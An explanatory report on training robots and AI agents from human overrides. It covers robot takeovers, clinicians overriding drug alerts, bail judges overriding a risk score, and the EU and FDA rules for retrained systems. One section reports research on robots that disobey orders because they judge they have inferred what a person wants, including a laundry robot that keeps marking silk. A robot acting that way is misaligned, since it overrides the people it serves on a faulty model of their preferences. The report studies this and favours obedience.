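Human corrections are less reliable on humanoid robots, which have many more joints to control than a pair of arms with simple grippers. *ROVE* (2026), from the robotics division of the carmaker XPENG, reports that an operator who takes over in a motion-capture suit has to match the robot's posture, has little sense of touch, and has to start when the robot is already close to failing. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hand back before they make progress.

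The researchers trained a robot to copy these takeovers, as HG-DAgger does. It learned the operators' mistakes along with their knowledge, so it often hesitated in the same way and did worse on both test tasks than a robot trained only on demonstrations.

ROVE divides each takeover into an adaptation stage, while the operator is still adjusting, and a recovery stage. It applies a large penalty at the end of the adaptation stage. Without it, an attempt the operator rescued could count as a success, with the robot's mistake treated as only a short delay. A value function then scores both the human's and the robot's movements, and training favours the better ones.

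ROVE's value function is deliberately optimistic, so the robot measures its progress against a good recovery rather than a typical one. Suppose operators have recovered from the same position twice, once in 100 steps and once in 300. An ordinary estimate would be the average, 200 steps. If ROVE gives the faster recovery a weight of 0.9 and the slower one 0.1, its estimate is 120 steps.

Over three rounds, ROVE's success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. ROVE also had a higher average success rate than the π∗0.6 method. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading human corrections, because ROVE also trained its value function differently.

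*RePO-VLA* (2026) reports that a robot's success at folding a towel fell from 40% to zero when researchers added unedited recordings of failures and recoveries to the training data. This was probably in part because the robot was copying the failures too. Cutting up the recordings brought success back to 40%. A version that also weighted movements by their estimated value reached 70%, although it seems to have used more data.

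*SimPT* (2026) warns that the noisy value estimates used to grade corrections can be misleading in unfamiliar situations, which is where people are most likely to take over. *BEE* (2026) instead uses agreement between corrections. It predicts how a person would correct each part of a movement and how much those corrections would vary. The robot stays close to the human where corrections are consistent and has more freedom where they vary. For example, people guiding a plug into a socket might agree closely about its position but approach at different speeds. But people can be just as consistent about a habit, such as skipping the photograph for cheap items.

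### Obeying a person and learning what they want

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a more general version of this choice. In their model, a person orders a robot to take an action, and the robot decides whether to obey. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows how much each feature of an action matters, such as its speed or the risk of damage. The person sometimes gives a bad order. The probability of ordering action a is proportional to

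exp(Q(a)/β)

where Q(a) is the action's value to the person and β measures how erratic they are. If two actions are worth 1 and 0 and β is 1, the person orders the better one 73% of the time. An obedient robot therefore earns 0.73 on average. A robot that has correctly learned what the person cares about can choose the better action every time and earn 1.

The robot learns the person's preferences from the whole history of orders, because any single order may be a mistake but the mistakes tend to cancel out over many orders. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that makes the best use of this history never does worse on average than one that always obeys, provided that its model of the person is right. It does better unless it also always obeys, which is the best policy only when the person never makes a mistake. The more erratic the person, the more the robot can eventually gain, but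 the longer it takes to learn.

A robot with a wrong model of its operator's preferences can do worse than one that always obeys. Suppose a laundry robot's model includes only speed and neatness. An operator keeps taking over to fold silk shirts slowly, because the robot's grip marks the fabric. The model rates a faster, equally neat fold at least as highly, so the robot treats the slow folds as mistakes and goes on marking the silk. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and some would have done better by always obeying. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than necessary at first, but it still did better than a blindly obedient one.

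Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders, for example the first ten. For each one, it infers the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether they would lead it to the same action. If they often don't, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulation, this check helped when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. The silk orders would fail this check, because no combination of speed and neatness makes a slow fold the best choice.

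The proofs assume that people's mistakes are random. A habit isn't random, so a robot that saw the photograph skipped every time would infer that the shop didn't want photographs. The simulations also included only a person the robot should obey, whereas real robots have to consider who is giving the order. Milli and colleagues give the example of a car that should give way to a driver who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who switches to manual mode by accident. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

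A robot can give up the controls every time a person takes over, because its developers can decide afterwards how much of the correction it should copy. The π∗0.6 rule treats every correction as good, while ROVE grades corrections after the takeover. But ROVE's grades depend only on success and speed, so a careful correction can get the same grade as a hesitant one. If "success" doesn't include leaving silk unmarked, ROVE would teach the robot to fold silk faster even if the folding marks it. Developers could tell which feature was missing if a reason, such as "grip marks the silk", were recorded with the takeover.

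### When nobody takes over

An operator may let a bad movement continue because they were looking elsewhere, noticed too late, or decided that a crooked sleeve wasn't worth stopping for. They may also have been unable to do better, as with the T-shirts. Uninterrupted movements therefore can't all be treated as approved, and Physical Intelligence points out that a robot trained to copy its own past behaviour would keep making the same mistakes. Its method grades uninterrupted movements by the progress that followed, so many of them get the negative label. This guards against mistakes that slow the robot down or make it fail, but not against damage that the people marking the attempts don't notice.

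A laundry business that works with Physical Intelligence lists fewer interventions by its remote specialists among its improvements. The drop could mean that the robots fold better or that the specialists are catching fewer of the robots' mistakes. The same uncertainty affects any count of takeovers.

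## Medication alerts and bail decisions: how often overrides are right

A count of takeovers or corrections doesn't show whether the people who made them were right. Hospitals and courts offer better evidence, because researchers have checked overrides there against medical records or later arrests. In hospitals, software compares each new prescription with a set of rules and warns the prescriber of possible dangers. In bail courts, software adds up points to produce a risk score. Neither system is an AI agent, but in both cases a person sees the software's recommendation and can decide otherwise.

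### Dismissed drug alerts

When a doctor orders a drug that could interact badly with one the patient already takes, an alert appears. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors judged the overrides using patients' records and criteria based on published guidelines. They considered between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

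The type of alert explains part of this range. The table applies the rates from one of the reviewed studies, by Nanji and colleagues at a teaching hospital, to 1,000 alerts of each type.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Appropriately | Inappropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 819 | 790 | 29 |
| Drug interaction | 682 | 423 | 259 |
| Duplicate drug | 519 | 509 | 10 |

Clinicians often override an allergy alert because the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction, and they are usually right. Drug interactions are harder to judge, and more than a third of the overrides of interaction alerts were inappropriate. A system could therefore learn fairly safely from the allergy overrides but not from the interaction overrides, even though the same people made both. A shop's reviewers might likewise judge damaged goods more reliably than fraud, and a single accuracy figure for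 each reviewer would hide that difference.

Studies also disagree about the same type of alert. In another study, this time of outpatients, Nanji and colleagues judged only 12% of interaction overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports 68.2% for primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals in the same three years. That figure comes from 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, a group one might expect to do worse than average.

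Differences in the judging criteria may explain much of this gap. Experts within each study usually agreed closely (kappa scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this shows only that they applied their own study's criteria consistently. The judgements do seem to reflect real danger, since all five studies that examined patient harm linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

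A more recent hospital evaluation is more favourable to overrides. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, and pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. One combination of blood-thinning drugs caused almost half of all the alerts, and many warnings were false because the software did not account for facts about the patient or checked for interactions over too long a period. The share of bad overrides is probably at least 3.2%, because a pharmacist who recommended no change may have agreed with the prescriber or may not have looked closely.

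### Reasons chosen from a list

Many hospitals ask clinicians to choose a reason when they override an alert. For *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) collected a year of these reasons from ten US healthcare organisations. Clinicians had overridden 91% of about 3.1 million interaction alerts. The number of reasons on offer ranged from three at some sites to 100 at another.

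Two sites required a reason for every override, and they supplied three quarters of all the reasons in the study. At the other eight, clinicians gave a reason for only about 37% of overrides. Wright and colleagues sorted the reasons into 12 categories, five of which appear here:

| Category | Share of recorded reasons | Implication for the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 39.6% | The danger may be real |
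| Not clinically significant | 20.5% | The alert was wrong or unimportant |
| Benefit outweighs risk | 18.2% | The danger is real but worth accepting |
| Not related to drug interactions | 4.2% | None |
| Agreement with the alert | 0.6% | The alert was right |

Only in the second category, about a fifth of all reasons, did clinicians directly dispute the alert, so a system that treated every override as proof of a false alarm would misclassify most of the rest. In the last category, clinicians overrode the alert but intended to follow it, for example by ordering the new drug and then stopping the old one. Counting these overrides as disagreements would teach a model the opposite of what the clinicians thought.

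The most common reason, "will monitor", describes something the clinician has yet to do. The clinician usually has to order the monitoring separately and may forget. Only one of the ten sites let clinicians order such a precaution from the alert itself, and only for a few interactions. The recorded reason can therefore turn out to be false even if the clinician meant it. A model could learn from such records that a combination is safe with monitoring, even though some of the patients may never have been monitored.

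Other reasons are plainly careless. Seven of the ten sites offered options that made no sense for a drug interaction, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant", often because they used one list for every type of alert. Clinicians chose these irrelevant options 84,911 times. Careless choices that look sensible are much harder to find. Someone who picks at random from a list in which half the options are irrelevant will make about one plausible but meaningless choice for every irrelevant one.

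Wright and colleagues suspect that many clinicians pick the first option or a random one to get on with the order. They also cite earlier research in which people who had to write a reason often typed a space or random characters. Requiring a reason therefore produces more records but not necessarily more information. Shorter lists with only relevant options may help. Even sincere reasons can be unclear, and Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) note in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* that the pharmacists who review orders often find the reasons ambiguous.

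The shop's correction record has the same weakness. A reviewer in a hurry could choose "Wrong policy applied" for every override because it comes first in the list. The shop could shuffle the options and see whether each reason's share changes, which would show how many reviewers choose by position.

### Predicting overrides to silence alerts

Since clinicians override so many alerts, a hospital might train a model to predict which ones they will override and hide those. AHRQ PSNet's *The potential for leveraging machine learning to filter medication alerts*, a summary on a US government patient safety site, describes research at one medical centre where such filtering could have reduced alerts by 54%.

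Few hospitals have tried this in practice. Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, found only ten studies of AI methods for improving hospital drug alerts, including some that predicted clinicians' responses. In two of the ten, hospitals had put the methods into practice, and none of the studies validated its model on outside data. A later review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, also reports that hiding alerts according to prescribers' habits has shown promise only at single sites.

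A more basic problem is that predicting an override is different from judging that an alert is unnecessary. At Nanji and colleagues' rates, a model that correctly predicted every override and hid those alerts would hide 682 of every 1,000 interaction alerts, including 259 that clinicians were wrong to override. If all 318 alerts that clinicians accepted were also needed, the model would hide 259 of 577 needed alerts, or 45%.

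This might do no immediate harm in those 259 cases, because the clinician would have dismissed the alert anyway. Fewer interruptions might even lead clinicians to read the remaining alerts more carefully. But the predictor would also hide the other 423 alerts, some of which were useful. Many studies count an override as appropriate when the clinician's reason is "will monitor", but without the alert, the clinician might not think to monitor the patient. The predictor could therefore hide well over 259 useful alerts.

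Hiding an alert also removes the chance to change the clinician's mind. A clearer warning or a pharmacist's call might have prevented some of the 259 mistakes, but once the software hides the alert, there is no override to review. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that repeated false alarms can make overriding automatic, so clinicians miss real dangers too. A predictor trained on these habitual overrides would keep predicting them even after the hospital had fixed the false alarms that caused the habit.

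Vanderbilt University Medical Center has tested an alternative in which the model proposes changes and people decide on them. VUMC News' *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) describes a model that looked for patterns in the alerts that staff dismissed. In one example, staff were less likely to accept a reminder about breast cancer screening if the patient was in a hospice. The hospital could then stop the reminder for hospice patients and defend the change on medical grounds, which it could not do if its only reason were that doctors usually ignore the reminder.

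The researchers analysed 1,727 such suggestions. Hospital staff had later made 76 of the changes by hand, and interviews with clinicians supported another 20. These 96 changes would have removed 9.3% of nearly three million alerts. Nobody had confirmed the other 94% of suggestions, though they weren't necessarily wrong, and a system that automatically hid alerts would have acted on some of them. Vanderbilt's approach resembles sending a complaint to a domain owner, except that the complaint is a pattern in thousands of overrides.

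### Judges and a risk score

Experts who review drug alerts mostly judge whether an override was reasonable, whereas researchers studying bail decisions can use what happened afterwards to assess overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. The *Review of Economic Studies* published a version in 2025.

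A bail judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial. In this city, an algorithm scored each defendant using facts such as age, previous arrests and pending charges, and recommended detaining the riskiest 16%. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime. They overrode 18% of the recommendations. Of the defendants the algorithm would have detained, 54% went free, and of those it would have released, 12% stayed in jail.

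Comparing misconduct rates directly would be unfair to lenient judges, because a judge who releases more people may have to release riskier ones. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The effect of the judge's discretion is

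Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

where M is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. A positive Δ means that the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends, but ranks defendants by risk in the same order, has a Δ of zero.

### The missing outcomes

The misconduct rate is easy to calculate for the defendants a judge released, but not for those the algorithm would have released. The judge detained some of them, so nobody can observe whether they would have returned to court. This is known as the selective labels problem, where a decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

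The problem is worse for harsh overrides than for lenient ones. If a judge frees someone against the algorithm's advice, the court eventually finds out whether that was a mistake, but if a judge jails someone the algorithm would have freed, nobody can observe what that person would have done on release. Similarly, if a reviewer at the shop suspects fraud and blocks a refund that the agent had approved, the shop may never learn whether the customer was honest. An agent trained on this override would learn to treat similar requests as suspicious, and no later record would show it if the reviewer was wrong.

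Angelova and colleagues solved the problem by using the fact that the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within a given shift. The judges therefore saw similar defendants on average but released different shares of them. The researchers took defendants with risk scores below a certain level, plotted the misconduct rate of each judge's defendants against the judge's release rate, and extended the trend line to a release rate of 100%.

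Suppose that judges who release 80% of the group see a misconduct rate of 12%, and judges who release 90% see 13%. Extending a straight line through these two points to a release rate of 100% gives 14%, an estimate of the misconduct rate for the whole group, including people whom some judges detained. Repeating this for different risk scores gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

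This result depends on extending the line correctly. Other ways of drawing it gave similar results. In one version that relied less on the line, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90% in the main analysis.

### Which judges beat the algorithm

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion, and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. That estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from less than half to almost all.

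The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides, so a judge in that group may have made many good overrides that the bad ones outweighed. The overall result is still poor. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. If that estimate is right, the jailed defendants were less risky than the released ones, but it is too uncertain to be sure.

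Other goals the judges might have had, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups equally, do not seem to explain the results. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. The judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to do better on racial fairness.

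The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and didn't differ reliably from them in experience, gender, race, politics or legal training. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. However, this was the only statistically significant difference among eight characteristics, and it was only narrowly significant, so it could be due to chance.

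How judges used information the algorithm lacked did seem to matter. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the facts available to the original algorithm. The better judges outperformed this imitation, probably because they knew something useful that wasn't in those facts. The results also suggest that whatever else the worse judges considered mostly added noise, since they did worse than the imitation.

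An agent that learns from an erratic reviewer's overrides may make better decisions than the reviewer, because it doesn't reproduce their inconsistency. If the reviewer is an expert, the agent may do worse than they do when the correction record leaves out what they noticed. Having reviewers write down their reasons is one way to preserve that knowledge.

Some of this noise came from the worse judges putting too much weight on facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little on warnings that court staff had added to the file. These judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. This didn't detectably improve misconduct rates among their defendants. An agent trained on overrides from those days would learn the judges' reaction to an unrelated case.

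Angelova and colleagues also asked the judges which factors they considered when setting bail payments. The worse judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more to mental health, drug use and money. The reasons judges give may therefore be more useful than their seniority for deciding whose overrides to trust, though these judges were describing their general approach rather than explaining individual cases.

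Overrides can also reflect pressure on the person making them. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges' behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Anyone training a system on data from the weeks before an election would have seen fewer overrides and could have wrongly concluded that its recommendations had improved.

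An organisation might want its agent to learn only from its best reviewers, but identifying them takes a lot of data. The judges averaged about 610 cases each, and the researchers still considered most individual estimates too imprecise to rate a particular judge. Skill did persist, however. A judge who was predicted from the first half of their cases to be one percentage point worse than the algorithm was about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

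Companies can cheaply copy one part of this study by assigning cases to reviewers at random. If a shop sends all its difficult returns to its most experienced reviewer, their record may look worse than a beginner's. Random assignment gives each reviewer a similar mix of cases, so differences between their records are more likely to reflect skill.

### When the reviewer makes no correction

Clinicians can get into the habit of dismissing alerts if most of them are useless. People reviewing an agent that is usually right are more likely to get into the habit of approving everything. Many systems then treat the absence of a correction as a sign that the output was good.

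A doctor who explicitly accepts an alert may still override it later. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many doctors who changed an order after an alert later entered the original order again. The study therefore counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. A log of only the doctor's first response would have counted these cases as agreement.

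In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026), who work for a company called Pheo, propose using the correction rate to decide how much freedom an agent should have. In their design, the agent starts by observing people, then produces drafts that a person reviews in full. Next, its outputs need a person's approval before they take effect, and eventually it can work alone under monitoring. It earns each level separately for each skill, so it might answer delivery questions on its own while still needing approval for refunds.

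For a group W of consecutive outputs, the correction rate is

ρ(W) = (1/|W|) × Σ c(x)

where |W| is the number of outputs in the group and c(x) is 1 if output x required a human correction and 0 otherwise. Once the agent has started producing drafts, it can move up a level only if it meets these conditions:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three groups earlier.
- The correction rate is no higher than a set limit.
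- If the organisation has a validated way to score quality automatically, a large enough share of the outputs reaches an acceptable score.
- A person explicitly authorises the promotion.

The software demotes the agent automatically if the correction rate rises above another limit or if new cases are too different from earlier ones. Requiring a person to approve promotions but not demotions is sensible because giving an agent too much freedom is usually more dangerous than giving it too little.

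There is very little evidence for the proposal so far. Weber and Taneja ran a small test with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, in which one language model wrote answers and another scored them. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 when the system received material about an expert's methods. But the scoring criteria came from the same preparatory work with the expert, which makes a large gain likely, and the test included no measure of statistical uncertainty. No agent was promoted or demoted in the test, so the rule is untested.

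Suppose the shop's returns agent handles 200 messages and gets 20 wrong. The reviewer notices and corrects eight of those errors. The correction rate is 8/200 = 4%, although the true error rate is 10%. The reviewer's catch rate, the share of errors they notice and correct, is 8/20 = 40%.

If the shop's limit is 5%, the agent meets the second condition. It could also meet the first. Suppose the same reviewer caught 16 of 20 errors three groups earlier, when the work was new and they were paying more attention. The correction rate has since fallen from 8% to 4%, so the agent seems to have halved its errors, even though only the reviewer's attention has changed.

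The formula counts outputs that *required* a correction, but the software can count only the corrections that someone made. This also weakens the demotion rule, because people step in only for exceptions once the agent works alone, so the correction rate may stay low however many mistakes it makes. The automatic quality score could catch some of these mistakes, provided it doesn't miss the same ones as the agent.

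Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They recommend "periodic seeded checks", which means planting errors to see whether the reviewer notices them, but don't explain how the results should affect the decision to promote an agent.

### Estimating the catch rate with planted errors

The shop could plant 50 replies with known mistakes among the agent's real ones and count them separately. If the reviewer corrects 20 of them, the estimated catch rate is 40%. Dividing the correction rate for the real replies by the catch rate gives

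estimated error rate = 4% / 0.40 = 10%

which is the true figure. The shop would also need to stop any planted mistake that the reviewer missed from reaching a customer.

The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- **The planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones.** If they are more obvious and the reviewer catches 80% of them, the estimate is only 5%, and the agent looks twice as good as it is.
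- **The reviewer can't recognise a test.** Someone who knows that the checks come on Mondays may be careful only on Mondays.
- **There are enough planted errors.** With 20 caught out of 50, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%. The error rate could then be between about 7% and 15%, before allowing for chance in the eight real corrections.
- **Every correction of a real reply is justified.**

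Planted errors also can't reveal a kind of mistake that the shop doesn't recognise, because nobody will think to plant it. An expert could instead carefully check a random sample of the agent's work. Nobody would need to invent errors, but the check would take more of the expert's time and would still miss mistakes that the expert would also make.

The last assumption in the list is often false, as the studies of clinicians and judges show. Let e be the agent's true error rate, k the catch rate and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The correction rate is then

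ρ = e × k + (1 − e) × f

In Bono's phishing trial, people corrected 54% of the agent's wrong "not malicious" verdicts (k) and 14% of its right ones (f). If 10% of such verdicts were wrong, the correction rate would be 0.1 × 0.54 + 0.9 × 0.14 = 18%. That would overstate the agent's error rate, and dividing it by the catch rate k would raise the estimate to 33%.

Rearranging the formula solves this:

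e = (ρ − f) / (k − f) = (0.18 − 0.14) / (0.54 − 0.14) = 10%

To use this estimate, an organisation has to measure f, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides, as well as k, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides. It can measure f by including outputs it knows to be correct and counting how many the reviewer overrides. The estimate becomes unreliable when k and f are close together, because the reviewer is then almost as likely to override a correct output as a wrong one. The organisation then can't judge how well the agent is doing from which outputs the reviewer overrides or accepts.

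## What EU and US rules say about systems that learn from overrides

A company that retrains medical software on clinicians' overrides keeps changing a product that has already passed its safety checks. In both the EU and the US, the company can avoid repeating those checks for every change if it describes the changes in advance. For example, a hypothetical triage tool uses the symptoms and vital signs of patients arriving at an emergency department to rate them as urgent or non-urgent. Nurses can change the ratings, and the maker retrains the tool on those corrections every month.

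### Which systems count as high-risk

The EU's AI Act has rules on overrides, logs and continued learning, but they apply only to high-risk systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper from a series that Apple and Microsoft supported, describes two ways a system can qualify. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under a safety law listed in the Act's Annex I and needs checking by an outside body. Or it can have a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. A provider (the company that puts the system on the market) can decide that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work, but the authorities can overturn that decision.

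The triage tool is probably high-risk on both grounds, because Annex III lists emergency triage and software like this is usually a medical device. An agent that ranks job applicants would also be high-risk. The shop's returns agent and Bugbot normally wouldn't be, so their makers could ignore these rules.

For now, the maker of the triage tool could do the same. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which postpones them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system that falls under both annexes follows the approval procedure for its product, in this case the one for medical devices. But the article that sets the dates doesn't cover this overlap, so the maker would be wise to plan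 for December 2027.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A tool that retrains every month could lose this exemption much sooner than one that never changes. The European Union didn't define when retraining counts as a change of design.

The Omnibus removed machinery, including some robots, from the direct scope of most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to machinery law by August 2028.

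### Overrides, logs and feedback loops

Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can override. According to the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it and stop it safely. A triage tool that didn't let a nurse change its ratings would fail this requirement.

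Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on software. It has no matching requirement for the opposite mistake, overruling software that was right, although evidence from hospitals and courts suggests this is common. It also doesn't require people to give a reason when they override a system, or the system to learn from the override.

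Under Article 12, a high-risk system must automatically record events that help people identify risks, monitor the system and notice substantial modifications. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer (here, the hospital) to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act lists the fields a log must contain only for remote biometric identification. The triage log should at least show the tool's rating, the nurse's change, the time and the software version, because nobody could monitor the effect of overrides without them.

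Six months is a short time to keep logs for a system that learns from overrides. An override can still affect ratings a year later through the model's weights, and by then the hospital may have deleted the log entry. To trace an error the model has learned, the maker would have to keep the overrides used to train each version for as long as that version or its successors were in use, but data protection law may limit how long it can keep patients' records.

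Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, requires developers of systems that continue to learn in use to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops.

The triage tool could easily create one. Suppose that in one month it rates 100 urgent patients as non-urgent, and the nurses notice 40 of these mistakes. If the maker treats every unchanged rating as correct, the new training data will contain 60 wrong answers for these patients and only 40 right ones. Retraining could strengthen the mistake even though all 40 overrides were right. The maker could reduce this risk by checking unchanged ratings against what later happened to the patients.

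A nurse's own bias fits more naturally under Article 10 than Article 15(4), because it enters through her correction and not through the tool's output. Article 10 sets quality standards for training data and requires providers to look for bias in it. The Omnibus lets providers use sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, if not sooner.

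### Planning changes before approval

A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market and again after a "substantial modification". According to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

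It is unclear whether this exception covers monthly retraining. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes systems "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The triage tool arguably doesn't fit that description, because it stays fixed until its maker releases a new version.

The maker may not need the exception, however, because the Act's general definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment. CERRE discusses a similar case, in which a company recalibrates a hospital's surgical risk score on more recent patients under a plan it has already declared. CERRE concludes that this probably wouldn't be a substantial modification, but it also lists routine retraining on fresh data as ambiguous, because performance may shift between groups of people. A written plan with clear limits is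 therefore much safer than assuming that retraining is ordinary maintenance.

Approval under the AI Act may also not be enough, because EU medical device law has its own test for significant software changes. The maker's plan has to satisfy both laws.

In the US, the maker can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, recommends three parts:

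- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews the maker's plan for future changes together with the device. The maker then doesn't need a new submission for each change in the plan, though a change outside it may need one. The maker sets the pass marks for new versions in advance. If a version fails, the maker records the failure and doesn't release that version.

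The FDA issued its guidance on predetermined change control plans as a draft in April 2023 and in final form in December 2024, according to *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), a summary by the law firm King & Spalding. The National Law Review dates the next version to 18 August 2025. The guidance consists of recommendations, so a maker could propose another approach, but once the FDA has authorised a plan, the maker has to follow it.

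Most US companies whose agents learn from overrides don't make medical devices. They can use the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It recommends that plans for monitoring a system in use include ways to capture and evaluate input from users, handle appeals and overrides, and manage changes. The advice to evaluate input is an important addition to Article 14, because an organisation that followed it would check whether its reviewers' overrides were right before training on them. Appeals would also let affected people, such as a customer who thinks a refund decision is wrong, correct the system.

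### A year of retraining the triage tool

The maker's plan for the triage tool might allow monthly changes to how the tool weighs the information it already uses for adult patients. Extending the tool to children, adding X-rays as an input or using it to decide who can go home would fall outside the plan. The table separates what the rules require from sensible additions.

| Task | Main requirements | Sensible additions |
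|---|---|---|
| Logging | EU: automatic logs that the maker and hospital keep for at least six months | The nurse's reason, and a list of the overrides behind each version |
| Testing | EU: the tool must still meet standards for accuracy, robustness and data quality. US: the maker must run the tests in its authorised plan | A comparison with the version that the assessors originally approved |
| Approval | EU and US: outside review of the plan before the first release, and possibly another review for a change outside it | A senior clinician's approval of each monthly version |

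The most important choice is what to test against. As with Airbnb's test, the nurses' overrides can't reveal mistakes the nurses share. Suppose the maker therefore asks senior clinicians to review 2,000 past cases, and they find that 400 of the patients were urgent. The approved version identifies 384 of these (96%), and the plan sets the minimum at 380 (95%).

In March the nurses are short of beds and change many ratings from urgent to non-urgent. The version trained on these overrides identifies only 376 of the 400 urgent patients (94%). The maker withholds it, and the hospital keeps using February's version.

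A fixed minimum also guards against gradual decline that could go unnoticed across Composer's frequent releases. CERRE suggests that regulators could address this through periodic reassessments of whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. The law does not yet require this, and CERRE acknowledges that it would raise compliance costs.

An overall score can still hide harm to a small group. If only 40 of the 400 urgent patients are over 80, missing one more of them lowers the group's score by 2.5 points, so the maker couldn't tell a real decline from chance. It would need more cases from such groups before promising a meaningful limit in the plan.

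The triage tool could also pass all its own tests and still make other software perform worse. In CERRE's hospital example, the recalibrated risk score feeds into one system that advises on anaesthesia and another that monitors patients for deterioration. Both had been tested with the old scores. If the triage tool's ratings feed into a system that helps decide who gets a bed, the maker and the hospital should test the two together. CERRE finds it unclear how the rules on substantial modification apply when each system passes its own tests but the combination creates a risk.

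Testing on past cases also has a legal advantage over testing on current patients. If the maker used the new version for half the patients, as in an A/B test, regulators could treat the test as research or as a release of the modified system. The Act has a procedure for trials of high-risk systems in real conditions, which requires a testing plan, registration and, usually, participants' informed consent. The European Union extended this procedure to medical devices in the Omnibus, but getting consent from emergency department patients every month would be difficult.

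### Lessons stored outside the model

The maker could store feedback instead of retraining the tool every month. For example, a nurse might write that patients who faint while taking blood thinners should be classed as urgent, and the tool would retrieve her note whenever a similar patient arrives.

None of the EU or FDA provisions described here explicitly addresses this case, but their wording is broad enough to include it. The EU definition concerns a change to an AI *system*, not only to its model, and the FDA refers to "device modifications". If the nurse's note has the same effect on patients as retraining, it would be hard to argue that it isn't a change to the system. It is less clear whether one note is a *substantial* modification, and if not, how many notes would be.

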